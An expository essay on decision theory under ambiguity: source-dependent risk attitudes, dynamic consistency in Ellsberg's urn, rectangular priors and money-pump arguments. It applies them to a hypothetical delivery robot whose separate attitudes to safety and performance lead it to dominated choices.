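The two rules agree on the fixed speeds because adding safety and performance first makes no difference when each depends on its own source of uncertainty. The second rule also ranks the flexible plan correctly.

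However, it does so by using an optimistic probability for something that affects safety. Under the flexible plan, the robot drives fast whenever the lift is out, and the rule uses an 80% chance that the lift works. If the chance is only 20%, expected safety falls by 6 units. The robot is cautious only about the floor, even if its designer wanted it to be cautious about injuries. This is adequate if only the floor can cause injuries, but then the robot must be unable to trade safety for time.

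Separate sources make the split agent coherent, in the sense that it avoids dominated choices, but only while they stay separate. Attaching the attitudes to sources instead of to values works more generally, but it is a different policy, and the two differ exactly when something other than the expected source affects safety.

### Do people's attitudes follow the source or the value?

Psychologists and economists have measured both kinds of variation. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) models a person's willingness to bet on an event E from source S as w(P(E)), where P(E) is the person's own probability for the event and w is a curve that can differ between sources. It summarises each curve with two numbers, pessimism and insensitivity, taken from the best-fitting straight line. Pessimism is higher when the line is lower overall, and insensitivity is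 higher when the line is flatter, so that the person's willingness to bet changes little as the event becomes more likely.

In their first experiment, 67 students valued bets on two urns that each held eight balls. The known urn had one ball of each of eight colours, while the unknown urn could have several balls of some colours and none of others. Each student made 26 series of choices between a bet and a range of sure amounts. The bet typically paid €25 if a ball of certain colours was drawn. When a bet won on seven of the eight colours, the students gave winning a median weight of 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown urn. When it won on only one colour, the median weight was 0.19 for both. Pessimism was significantly higher for the unknown urn (0.04) than for the known urn (−0.08). The estimated utility of money was the same for both urns, so the difference was in the students'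 attitudes towards the urns, not the prize.

The second experiment used three natural sources of uncertainty: the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all on a day about three months later. For each of 62 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues found ranges of values that the student considered equally likely, then measured how much the student would pay to bet on them. Half the students had a chance to play one of their choices for real, for up to €1,000. In that group, pessimism was −0.11 for known probabilities, −0.01 for the Paris temperature, 0.05 for the stock index and 0.06 for the foreign temperature. One student's pessimism was 0.12 for Paris and 0.55 for the foreign country. Students who were more pessimistic about known probabilities also tended to be more pessimistic about the other sources, with correlations of about 0.8. The other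 half made only hypothetical choices and showed no significant differences between sources.

These experiments varied the source but always used money as the prize. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018) varied both the source and the prize. The researchers gave 66 students in Rotterdam five kinds of ambiguous bet, each with ten possible results that the students had no reason to think one more likely than another. For each bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning that the student considered equally good.

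| Source | What was at stake | Aversion | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with ten colours | €500 or nothing | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Urn with ten colours | €250 now or in eight weeks | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Urn with ten colours | €5,000 now or in ten years (hypothetical) | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Which of ten Indian districts a child came from | €500 or nothing | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Which of ten viruses caused a disease | 50 more years of healthy life or one (hypothetical) | 0.03 | 0.34 |

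Aversion is 0 for someone neutral towards ambiguity and can be at most 1. Replacing money with waiting time made no significant difference to either number when the source was the urn. Replacing the urn with the districts reduced both when the prize stayed at €500. Individual students were also more consistent across prizes than across sources. The correlation between students' aversion in the first and third rows was 0.64, compared with 0.24 for the first and fourth.

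The first two rows are close to a direct test for a split attitude. The split agent chose differently when the prize changed from safety to performance with the same urn, but these students showed no such pattern. The result also suggests that the source of uncertainty could explain why consumers' attitudes differed between radio warranties, medicines and restaurants in the 1988 study. Those decisions differed in what was unknown as well as in what was at stake.

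The evidence is weaker for the comparison that matters most here, because money and waiting time are both fairly mild stakes and the only bets about health also changed the source. Nobody in the experiment bet on an urn for the chance to avoid an injury. Li and colleagues mention that people may have seen the health outcomes as losses, which tend to produce less ambiguity aversion. They also chose the Indian districts partly to arouse positive feelings, by showing the students a photograph of a child whom a charity had helped. They say that general conclusions would require many more studies.

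Even a clear result about people would not show which attitudes are coherent. In 25–28% of the monotonicity tests in the three urn treatments, a student failed to value a bet more when it had more winning colours, but that doesn't mean a rational agent should do the same. Abdellaoui and colleagues say their aim is purely descriptive, and note that on the Bayesian view the differences between their curves are departures from rationality.

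### Risk attitudes that depend on the prize

Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, study preferences that are closer to the split agent's, since the attitude depends on the kind of prize. Their model concerns known probabilities. They imagine someone who values a holiday in Rome at $3,000, one in New York at $2,950, and one in Barcelona at $2,800. This person is risk-neutral about money, so a coin toss between $3,000 and $2,800 is worth $2,900 to them. But they prefer a coin toss between Rome and Barcelona to a certain trip to New York, because they tolerate more risk with city holidays than with money.

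In the model, every prize belongs to one domain, such as city holidays, and each domain has its own curve φ:

score of a lottery = the sum, over all domains, of (probability of the domain) × (sure utility as good as the lottery within that domain)

The agent finds the sure utility by averaging φ(utility) over the prizes in the domain and then applying the inverse of φ. If Barcelona has a utility of 0, New York 0.75 and Rome 1, and φ(t) = t⁴ for cities, then the coin toss between Rome and Barcelona has a sure utility of (1/2)^(1/4), or about 0.84, which is higher than New York's. An observer can usually work out the domains from the agent's choices, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

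Dillenberger and Lu prove that such preferences violate even a weak form of the independence axiom, which says that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize makes no difference. In an extension of their example, one ticket gives a trip to Rome on heads and to Barcelona on tails, and another gives $3,010 on heads and $2,810 on tails. The person prefers the money to the trip whichever way the coin lands, but values the holiday ticket at 0.84 and the money ticket at 0.55, and so chooses the holidays. They would give up as much as $68 on each side of the coin to have the uncertainty in holidays instead of money, just as the split agent gave up total value to move a swing from safety to performance.

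Companies that sell surprise trips find customers, so real people may well have these preferences. The customers could defend them by saying that they enjoy not knowing where they will go. If they do, a surprise trip to Rome is a better outcome than a planned one, and the first ticket is not dominated. A delivery robot's designer can't use this defence for safety and performance unless the uncertainty itself benefits someone.

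## Will the agent's plans survive new information?

An agent that judges acts by their worst-case total value never picks a dominated act in a single choice. But it can make a plan and then, after learning something new, prefer a different one. Economists have proposed several fixes. An agent that is ambiguity-averse about only some values has a similar problem, which those fixes don't solve.

### A reversal in Ellsberg's urn

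Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets $100. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black for another chance at $100.

Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of 2/3. A maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

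Then the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The usual way to revise a set of priors is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results. If a prior gives black a probability of b, it gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3 + b, so the updated probabilities are:

red, given not yellow = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

black, given not yellow = b / (1/3 + b)

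As b goes from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3, and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The worst cases are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red and abandons its plan.

The agent changes its mind because it has lost a hedge. Before the news, any prior that lowered the chance of black raised the chance of yellow by the same amount, so "black or yellow" had a known chance of winning. Once the news rules out yellow, the agent is left with a bet on black alone, and no bet on this urn is more ambiguous than that.

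Changing the updating rule doesn't help if the agent ignores prizes it can no longer win. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) compares this problem with one in which a yellow ball pays nothing. There the agent makes the other usual choice and plans to bet on red. After the news, the two problems are identical, so a consequentialist agent must make the same bet in both, although it planned different ones.

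### How bad is the reversal?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that reversals like this one show that the usual urn choices are a mistake. They borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains what it involves without adding new facts. They think people who make the usual choices should be embarrassed when they see where those choices lead.

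The outcome depends on how the agent deals with the reversal. A naive agent doesn't anticipate it. Suppose this agent can either take the bet on "red or yellow" or pay $1 to choose between red and black after the news, with yellow still paying $100. It pays the dollar because it intends to bet on black. After the news, it bets on red instead and ends up with "red or yellow" minus $1.

An agent with foresight avoids this trap, but it may refuse free information. If it bets before hearing whether the ball is yellow, it will bet on black, which is worth 2/3 of the prize. If it hears first, it knows it will bet on red, and that plan is worth only 1/3, so it would pay up to $33 not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who prefers not to look at all the data. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the smoker can't simply choose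 not to have the craving. But they regard a model of uncertainty as something the agent made up and is free to change.

A third kind of agent sticks to its plans, and the objection to it is that it takes sunk costs into account. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent pays a fee in advance, which raises the payment to $100. If the fee is $30, paying it and planning to bet on black is worth $66.67 − $30 = $36.67, while keeping the money and planning to bet on red is worth $33.33, so the agent pays. It wouldn't pay a $40 fee. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it therefore bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't, even though the fee can't be recovered and doesn't affect the chances of either colour.

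Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to calling a set of priors "beliefs". In Savage's theory, an agent makes the same choices whether it plans for everything in advance or waits for the news, updates its probabilities and then chooses. Its probabilities also change only when it learns facts. An ambiguity-averse agent can't have both of these properties in general. If it updates only on facts, it will sometimes drop its plans, and to keep them it has to let its updating depend on what it once stood to win.

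In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these are acceptable trade-offs. A theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity. Siniscalchi agrees that the naive agent is irrational, because it makes dominated choices, but defends the agent with foresight. When that agent bets early, it gives up information but gets to choose with its present preferences instead of its later ones. If it could commit to betting on black, it would have no reason to refuse the news, which it could always ignore.

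In the original example, the information is useless even to an agent that can bind itself, so Siniscalchi changes the payoffs. An agent that bets early must now choose between "red or yellow" and black alone, and the better of these is worth 1/3. An agent that waits can bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and take $100 if it is. That plan is worth 2/3, so the information is valuable. But an agent that can't bind itself knows it will bet on red after hearing "not yellow", so waiting is worth only 1/3, the same as betting early. Its lack of control exactly cancels the benefit of the information. In Siniscalchi's example with four states, the information keeps part of its value.

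On sunk costs, Siniscalchi points out that the fee only determines which plan is best. Without the fee, an agent due to be paid for yellow would still bet differently from one that wasn't. The lost yellow payment, not the fee, influences the later choice, and giving up consequentialism means allowing that influence.

The reply about information seems right but incomplete. The agent wants to bind itself only because it expects to disagree with itself later, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to that disagreement. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should accept the preferences people hold after reflection, and that a critic who still objects is expressing a personal taste. This attitude is reasonable toward people, but it is less useful to the designer of an agent, who decides what its preferences will be and has to compare the drawbacks of the options.

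Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that many of the objections don't apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's urn examples are a poor guide to why ambiguity-sensitive behaviour is appealing. Nehring proposes that a rational agent facing ambiguity aims for robustness, which makes its choices depend on context and can justify breaking the standard consistency conditions. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the field's founders with exposing a real gap in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them.

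### Enlarging the set of priors

The most popular solution in applied work keeps consequentialism and dynamic consistency but restricts the set of priors. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) define dynamic consistency by comparing two acts that give the same results up to now. If the agent will find the first at least as good as the second whatever it learns next, it must find the first at least as good now. They prove that, under some background conditions, an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates prior by prior and its set of priors is rectangular.

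A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes the probabilities of the next piece of news from one prior in the set, and the updated probabilities after each possible piece of news from any prior in the set.

The natural set of priors for the urn fails this test when the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. One prior gives yellow a probability of 2/3. Another gives yellow a probability of 0 and, if the ball isn't yellow, gives red 1/3 and black 2/3. Combining the first prior's probability for yellow with the second prior's updated probabilities gives 2/3 for yellow, 2/9 for black and 1/9 for red. This distribution isn't in the set, because the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

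The repair is to add every such combination. The agent can then work out the value of an act backward from the end:

value now = the minimum, over all plausible probabilities for the next piece of news, of the expected value of (utility now + β × value after the news)

The discount factor β can be 1 here, and the only utility comes at the end. After "not yellow", the bet on black is worth 0 and the bet on red is worth 1/3. After "yellow", either plan is worth 1. The probability of yellow can be as low as 0, so beforehand the plan to bet on black is worth 0 and the plan to bet on red is worth 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and still does so after learning "not yellow".

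The agent is now consistent, but it no longer makes the usual choice between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". It also treats the probability of red as anything from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the drawback and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

They defend the larger set by distinguishing the hypotheses an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. That set of priors can also reflect how the agent reasons about the future. In many applications no such defense is needed, because it is natural to describe beliefs one step at a time. For example, a quantity might go up or down by 1 each period, with the probability of going up always between 40% and 60%. Any such one-step description generates exactly one rectangular set.

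Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, give a reason to enlarge a set that is based on evidence. In their example, an urn of 100 balls has as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has a known chance of 1/2. The agent will learn either that the ball is red or blue, or that it is yellow or pink. After either piece of news, the bet could have any chance of winning from 0 to 1, so a cautious agent will prefer a sure half of the prize. If the agent will have that preference whatever it learns, dynamic consistency requires it to have the same preference now.

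With the enlarged set, the agent prefers the sure half. Ceron and Vergopoulos see this as the agent recognising ambiguity in the evidence that it misses when it looks only at the overall chance. But the agent now values the bet at 0, so it would give up almost half the prize to avoid what it knows is a fair coin toss, because it has discarded the information that red matches yellow and blue matches pink.

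A set of priors that is rectangular for one sequence of news may not be for another. The original set for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, since every prior gives red a probability of 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information arrives. The objection has less force for a robot whose designer knows what kind of information its sensors will report and when. Still, adding a sensor could change the robot's set of priors before the sensor reports anything.

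The smooth ambiguity model has a corresponding condition, and it is stricter. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, consider an agent that will learn which of two events has happened, each of which leaves at least two states possible. Given a smooth, strictly concave φ and some technical conditions, they prove that the agent can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in only three kinds of case:

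- The agent knows the probability of each event, so only what happens within the events is ambiguous.
- The agent knows the probabilities within each event, so no ambiguity is left after the news.
- The curve φ is exponential, which means that the agent's aversion to ambiguity stays the same as it becomes better off. In addition, its beliefs within each event must lead to the same ranking of acts whatever probability it gave that event beforehand.

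Applying the smooth model one step at a time doesn't remove this restriction. That procedure is always consistent, but Savochkin and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the agent's overall preferences then fit the smooth model only in the same three kinds of case.

They also give an example of what happens otherwise, using Ellsberg's urn with a logarithmic φ and every proportion of black to yellow equally likely. The agent updates each prior but keeps the weights it gave them. Converting their scores into equally good known chances of winning gives:

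| Bet if the ball isn't yellow | Before the news | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 67% | 39% |
| Red | 64% | 52% |

This agent also abandons its plan to bet on black, and would pay a little to stay uninformed.

### Letting the plan decide which priors to keep

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the usual ambiguity-averse choices and dynamic consistency, and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, and which ones it keeps depends on its plan and on the other options it had.

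To apply their method, start with a prior under which the planned act is at least as good as every available act that differs from it only within the event the agent has learned. Update that prior. Then add the updates of other priors, as long as they give the planned act at least as high an expected utility. Many sets meet these conditions, and the most cautious choice is the largest one. If the agent can also toss a coin to decide between red and black, the largest sets for the urn are these:

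| Payment for yellow | Plan | Priors the agent keeps | Worst case for red | Worst case for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Bet on black | Black at least as likely as red | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | Bet on red | Red at least as likely as black | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent now follows its plan in both problems. In this table it could also have kept only the prior that makes red and black equally likely, and used it for both. But in general, no single set of priors works for both problems. Suppose a third option pays $60 on either red or black, in addition to any payment for yellow, and the plans stay the same. After the news, the agent will bet on red only if its lowest probability for red is at least 60%, and on black only if its lowest probability for black is at least 60%. No set of probabilities satisfies both conditions.

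Hanany and Klibanoff require only that an update rule keep the chosen plan at least as good as every other available option. They prove that no such rule can preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available options, or guarantee that its plan remains better than options it never had. A plan that was strictly better than an alternative may also become only equally good, and no rule can guarantee against this.

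Al-Najjar and Weinstein call the method a distortion of beliefs because the agent hears the same news in both problems but draws different conclusions about the urn. They add that the method gives no guidance beyond "make the best plan and stick to it", since the agent must know the plan before it can update.

Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings and gives a sharper example. Suppose the urn has 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and keeps all its priors after the news. If yellow pays $100, betting on black is one of two equally good plans, and an agent that chooses it can keep only the prior with exactly 30 black balls. So after the same news, one agent faces ambiguity and the other doesn't, which is odd if ambiguity is about how much an agent knows.

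### Planning only for what the agent expects to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict rests on a mistake about what the agent is planning for. In Hill's example, an investor knows that a new drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, but doesn't know the chances of good or bad performance. The investor makes the usual choices, and later learns only that the performance isn't bad. The example has the same structure as the urn, with "regular" as red, "good" as black and "bad" as yellow.

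The standard argument treats the investor's original choice as a plan for hearing "not bad". But the investor may also have thought the company might report nothing. Then the original choice was a plan for at least two possibilities. An investor who would bet on good performance after hearing nothing, and on regular performance after hearing "not bad", has no single later preference that the original choice could contradict.

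Hill also considers an investor who expects to learn exactly whether the performance is bad. Dynamic consistency, properly stated, then requires the investor's set of priors to be essentially rectangular. An investor with such a set doesn't make the usual choices, so the argument applies to no one. Anyone who does make those choices must expect to learn something else.

Hill proves that an ambiguity-averse agent refuses information only when accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to get. The refused information therefore isn't free, so refusing it isn't unreasonable.

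Hill's argument is convincing when applied to people, because an outsider can easily be wrong about what they expect to learn. But a robot's designer usually knows what the robot expects to learn, and in that case the argument leads back to rectangular sets and their drawbacks.

### The split agent's reversal

Return to the delivery robot whose floor is dry with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and to acts f and g, where f has the higher total value by 1 on either floor. Suppose the robot can measure the floor before it sets off, and then drive as in f or as in g. That gives it four plans:

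| Plan | Total if dry | Total if wet | Split agent | Pessimist about total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f on either floor | 15 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| f if dry, g if wet | 15 | 4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| g if dry, f if wet | 14 | 5 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| g on either floor | 14 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The split agent plans to use g whether the floor is dry or wet. It then measures the floor and compares 15 with 14 if the floor is dry, or 5 with 4 if the floor is wet. Either way, it switches to f, as it knew in advance it would.

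Only the sum of the two halves of the agent's formula favours g before the measurement and f after it, whatever the result. Each half is consistent on its own. The lowest expected safety favours g before the measurement, and afterwards safety favours f if the floor is dry and g if it is wet. The highest expected performance also favours g before the measurement, and afterwards performance favours g if the floor is dry and f if it is wet.

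Making the set of priors rectangular can't repair this, because it already is. The measurement reveals the state in one step, and the only possible distribution afterward gives that state a probability of 1, so mixing and matching produces no new priors. Epstein and Schneider's theorem doesn't apply to the split agent, since it assumes monotonicity. Their definition of dynamic consistency requires that if f will be better whatever the agent learns, f must be better now. When one observation reveals everything, this is very close to statewise dominance, so the reversal is the same violation of dominance as before, except that the conflicting preferences now occur at different times.

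The other repairs fail for similar reasons. Hanany and Klibanoff's method lets the agent discard priors, but once the robot knows the floor is dry, every prior it could keep becomes the same certainty, so no choice of priors can make 14 better than 15. A split agent could still resolve to stick to g, but it would be worse off on either floor. Using a smooth curve for each value instead of a best or worst case doesn't help either, because there is no ambiguity left after the measurement and the agent still compares total values.

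Hill's argument partly excuses a robot that thinks its sensor might fail. The robot could say that g was its plan in case it learned nothing, and it would stick to g in that case, though g would still be the worse act on either floor. The argument doesn't excuse a robot that is certain its sensor will work.

If the split agent could foresee its later choice, it would refuse to measure the floor. It values not measuring at 12 and measuring at only 7, because it would use f after measuring. It would therefore give up almost 5 units of total value on either floor to avoid measuring, and would end up almost 6 units worse off than if it had measured.

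Siniscalchi's defence of paying for commitment doesn't cover this case. If the ball is black, the maxmin agent that refuses to hear about the yellow ball wins a prize it would otherwise have missed, but the split agent gains nothing on either floor. The split agent also violates dominance, which both sides of the debate accept. Siniscalchi requires at minimum that rational preferences be transitive and not lead to dominated choices, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein take dominance for granted.

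The robot could adopt the recursive formula and work backward from what each act is worth on each floor. But on a dry floor, f is worth 15 and g is worth 14, and these totals don't show how much of the worth comes from safety. So a robot using the formula can be optimistic or pessimistic about what the measurement will show, but it must take the same attitude for both values.

The pessimist in the last column of the table does this, and ranks the four plans in the opposite order from the split agent. It plans to use f on either floor, and it still prefers f after the measurement. This doesn't depend on the numbers, because the pessimist satisfies statewise dominance and so can never prefer one act now but the other after every possible measurement result.

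The robot can still abandon a plan after learning only part of what matters, as the maxmin agent did in the urn example. Suppose its sensor could detect a puddle but couldn't tell a dry floor from a freshly waxed one. The designer would then have to choose between enlarging the set of priors, letting earlier plans influence how the robot updates its beliefs, and accepting that it will sometimes abandon its plans.

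## Can the split agent be exploited?

A money pump is a sequence of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Money pumps usually exploit intransitive preferences. The split agent ranks acts transitively, but its ranking changes when it learns the state of the floor, and a trader can profit from that change.

Suppose the delivery robot is about to carry out act f. A trader can switch it to act g, and later back to f, for fees in units of performance. Act f is better than g by 1 on either floor, but the split agent scores f at 7 and g at 12.

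1. The robot pays 1 unit to swap f for g. After the fee, g scores 11, which is still more than 7.
2. The robot learns whether the floor is dry or wet.
3. The trader offers to swap g back for f for another 0.5. On a dry floor, the robot compares a total value of 13.5 with 13, and on a wet floor it compares 3.5 with 3. It accepts either way.

The robot ends up with f minus 1.5 on either floor. It would have given up almost 5 units for the first swap and almost 1 for the second, so a greedier trader could take almost 6. The trader can't repeat the trick on the same floor, because the robot now knows the floor's state, but can start again with the next delivery.

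In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. This pump meets that condition because the trader makes the same offers whatever the floor is like, and the robot could know them all from the start.

### Foresight and resolve

How the robot fares depends on how it handles a sequence of choices. A naive agent plans to buy g and keep it because it doesn't foresee its own reversal, then abandons that plan after the measurement.

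A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backward from them. It sees that it would buy f back, so accepting the first trade would leave it with f minus 1.5, which scores 5.5. It therefore refuses the trade and keeps f.

A resolute agent, which sticks to its plans, buys g and refuses to swap back. It ends up with g minus 1, which is 0.5 worse on either floor than what the naive agent gets. Resoluteness is a poor defence here because the agent's plan is to carry out a dominated act.

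The sophisticated agent does well here, but a trader can exploit its foresight by changing the starting point. Suppose the robot already has g, and the trader will offer to swap g for f at a price of 0.5 once the robot knows the state of the floor. Before that, the trader offers to cancel the later offer for 1 unit. If the robot refuses, it expects to end up with f minus 0.5, which scores 6.5, but if it pays, it has g minus 1, which scores 11. So it pays, just as it would pay not to measure the floor, although it could have kept g for nothing by refusing both offers.

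Gustafsson uses this design, in which an agent pays in advance to escape a trade it knows it would accept, against agents that violate the independence axiom. The design also avoids a standard objection to working backward, which is that the agent may have to assume, for no obvious reason, that it would still choose rationally after an irrational choice. Here the recommended choice ends the trading at once, and Gustafsson shows that the agent then has to trust its rationality only at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.

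The table gives the robot's total value, first on a dry floor and then on a wet one. The last row is for an agent that is pessimistic about total value. This agent does the same thing whichever method it uses to make a sequence of choices.

| Agent | Starts with f, can buy g and swap back | Starts with g, can pay to cancel a later swap | One binding choice between f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive split agent | 13.5, 3.5 | 14.5, 4.5 | 14, 4 |
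| Sophisticated split agent | 15, 5 | 13, 3 | 14, 4 |
| Resolute split agent | 13, 3 | 14, 4 | 14, 4 |
| Pessimist about total value | 15, 5 | 14.5, 4.5 | 15, 5 |

The last column has no later choice to predict and no plan to keep, so neither foresight nor resolve can help. All three split agents take g, and if they started with f, they would give up almost 5 units to switch to g.

Some philosophers distrust every argument that depends on a sequence of choices. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), discusses Isaac Levi's view that practical losses can show a fault in an agent's attitudes only if they arise from choices made at a single time. Rabinowicz disagrees with Levi, but the split agent fails even Levi's test, because its losses can arise from choices made at a single time.

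### Pumping a uniform pessimist

An agent that is pessimistic about total value avoids these losses, but other money pumps can still exploit it. Gustafsson describes one that works against anyone who makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem.

Suppose a maxmin agent, whose utility is simply the amount of money it has, holds a ticket that depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets a $100 bet on "red or yellow". If it lands tails, the agent gets a $100 bet on black. After the toss, but before anyone draws a ball, the trader will offer a swap for $2:

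| Coin | Bet the agent has | Worst case | Bet on offer | Worst case after the $2 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red or yellow | $33.33 | Black or yellow | $64.67 |
| Tails | Black | $0 | Red | $31.33 |

The agent will accept either swap. Before the toss, however, the swaps have no value to it. The tickets with and without the swaps are the two packages in Raiffa's challenge. Each gives an even chance of $100, so the original ticket is worth $50 and the swapped one is worth $48 after the fee. If the trader offers to cancel the swaps for $1, the agent pays and ends up with its original ticket and $1 less. With a higher fee for the swaps, the trader could charge almost $33 to cancel them.

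Ambiguity-averse agents in general can be exploited through a sequence of trades, but only the split agent also loses in a single choice.

### Refusing dominated acts

The simplest repair is to make the split agent reject one of two acts if its total value is lower than the other's on both floors. Otherwise the agent compares scores as before.

The repair makes the agent's preferences intransitive. Let k be an act that gives 5 units of safety and 4.5 of performance on either floor, for a score of 9.5. Neither f nor g is better than k on both floors or worse on both, so the agent compares each with k by score. It prefers g to k (12 to 9.5) and k to f (9.5 to 7), but the new rule makes it prefer f to g.

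A trader can now exploit the agent through a cycle of swaps. Starting with g, the agent pays 0.5 units to swap to f, another 0.5 to swap to k, and another 0.5 to get back to g. It has lost 1.5 units without learning anything about the floor, so the trader can repeat the cycle immediately. The original split agent was not vulnerable to this money pump.

The repaired agent can be exploited even if it foresees its later choices. In a money pump that Gustafsson developed with Rabinowicz, the agent has the act g and will receive up to three offers, with trading ending as soon as it accepts one. The first offer is to keep g for a fee of 1, the second is to swap g for k, and the third is to swap g for f. The agent would accept f at the end, so the second offer is a choice between k and f, and it would take k. The first offer is therefore a choice between g minus 1, which scores 11, and k, which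 scores 9.5, so the agent pays the fee to keep the act it already had.

### Does exploitability show irrationality?

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational agent's choices should depend only on their consequences, not on the shape of the decision tree. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret over mistakes the agent could have recognised in advance, rather than regret over bad luck. Savage gives the example of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to his order for a $2,134.56 car because the difference looks trifling, though he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

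Hammond considers a set of rankings, one for each event the agent might learn has happened. The rankings are "prerational" if they can explain behaviour in every finite decision tree as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. Hammond proves that rankings are prerational exactly when each one is complete, transitive and satisfies independence, and together they satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle. If they also satisfy continuity and a form of state independence, the agent must maximise subjective expected utility. These conditions rule out the usual ambiguity-averse urn choices and theories that replace a single prior with a range of priors.

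This view is attractive because an agent that cares only about outcomes seems to have no reason to accept different outcomes just because the same options are rearranged. Yet the split agent ends up with g if it chooses in one step and with f if it measures the floor first.

Machina (1989) replies in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that Hammond's view ignores the risks an agent has already borne, which the agent may reasonably care about. Machina imagines a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin favours Abigail. If the mother ignored what might have happened, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. But she gives the treat to Abigail, because Benjamin has had his chance. In the same way, Machina argues,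 an agent that has borne a risk has in a sense consumed it, even if the bad result never came, so the risk can still be relevant to what the agent should do next.

Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, applied Machina's proposal to Schmeidler's early model of ambiguity aversion, in which the weights an agent gives to events need not add up to 1. They found that the agent's preferences after an update may no longer fit the model, though they remain ambiguity-averse.

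Gustafsson replies to Machina that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Once the outcomes include this difference, she can ignore the rest of the tree. This is convincing in the mother's case, but it leaves open which differences an agent may include. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, so the argument depends on a view about what it is rational to care about.

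The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, and the robot that starts with g illustrates its appeal. The sophisticated robot pays 1 unit to keep g, while a resolute robot with the same preferences and the same offers keeps it for nothing. If rationality is supposed to help an agent get what it wants, it is odd to call the sophisticated robot more rational.

Gustafsson replies that this stops sounding plausible once someone explains how the resolute agent keeps to its plan, and he finds six such explanations in the literature.

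| Version | How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers not to. | Its preferences already include everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan. | If it has to change its preferences to avoid a loss, the original ones were at fault. |
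| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan. | The power to bind itself is an extra option, which the original problem didn't include. |
| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast. | That preference belongs with its ordinary preferences. |
| Fine-grained | It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | Once the reasons for the plan are gone, having made it is no reason to follow it. |
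| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to depart from it. | It can still lose in pumps where it does prefer to depart. |

Some of these objections have less force for a machine. A designer can build a robot that stores a plan and carries it out, as in the constraint version. Gustafsson would say that the robot then faces a different decision problem and that its preferences are no more rational than before. That may be true, but a designer mainly wants the robot to avoid the loss.

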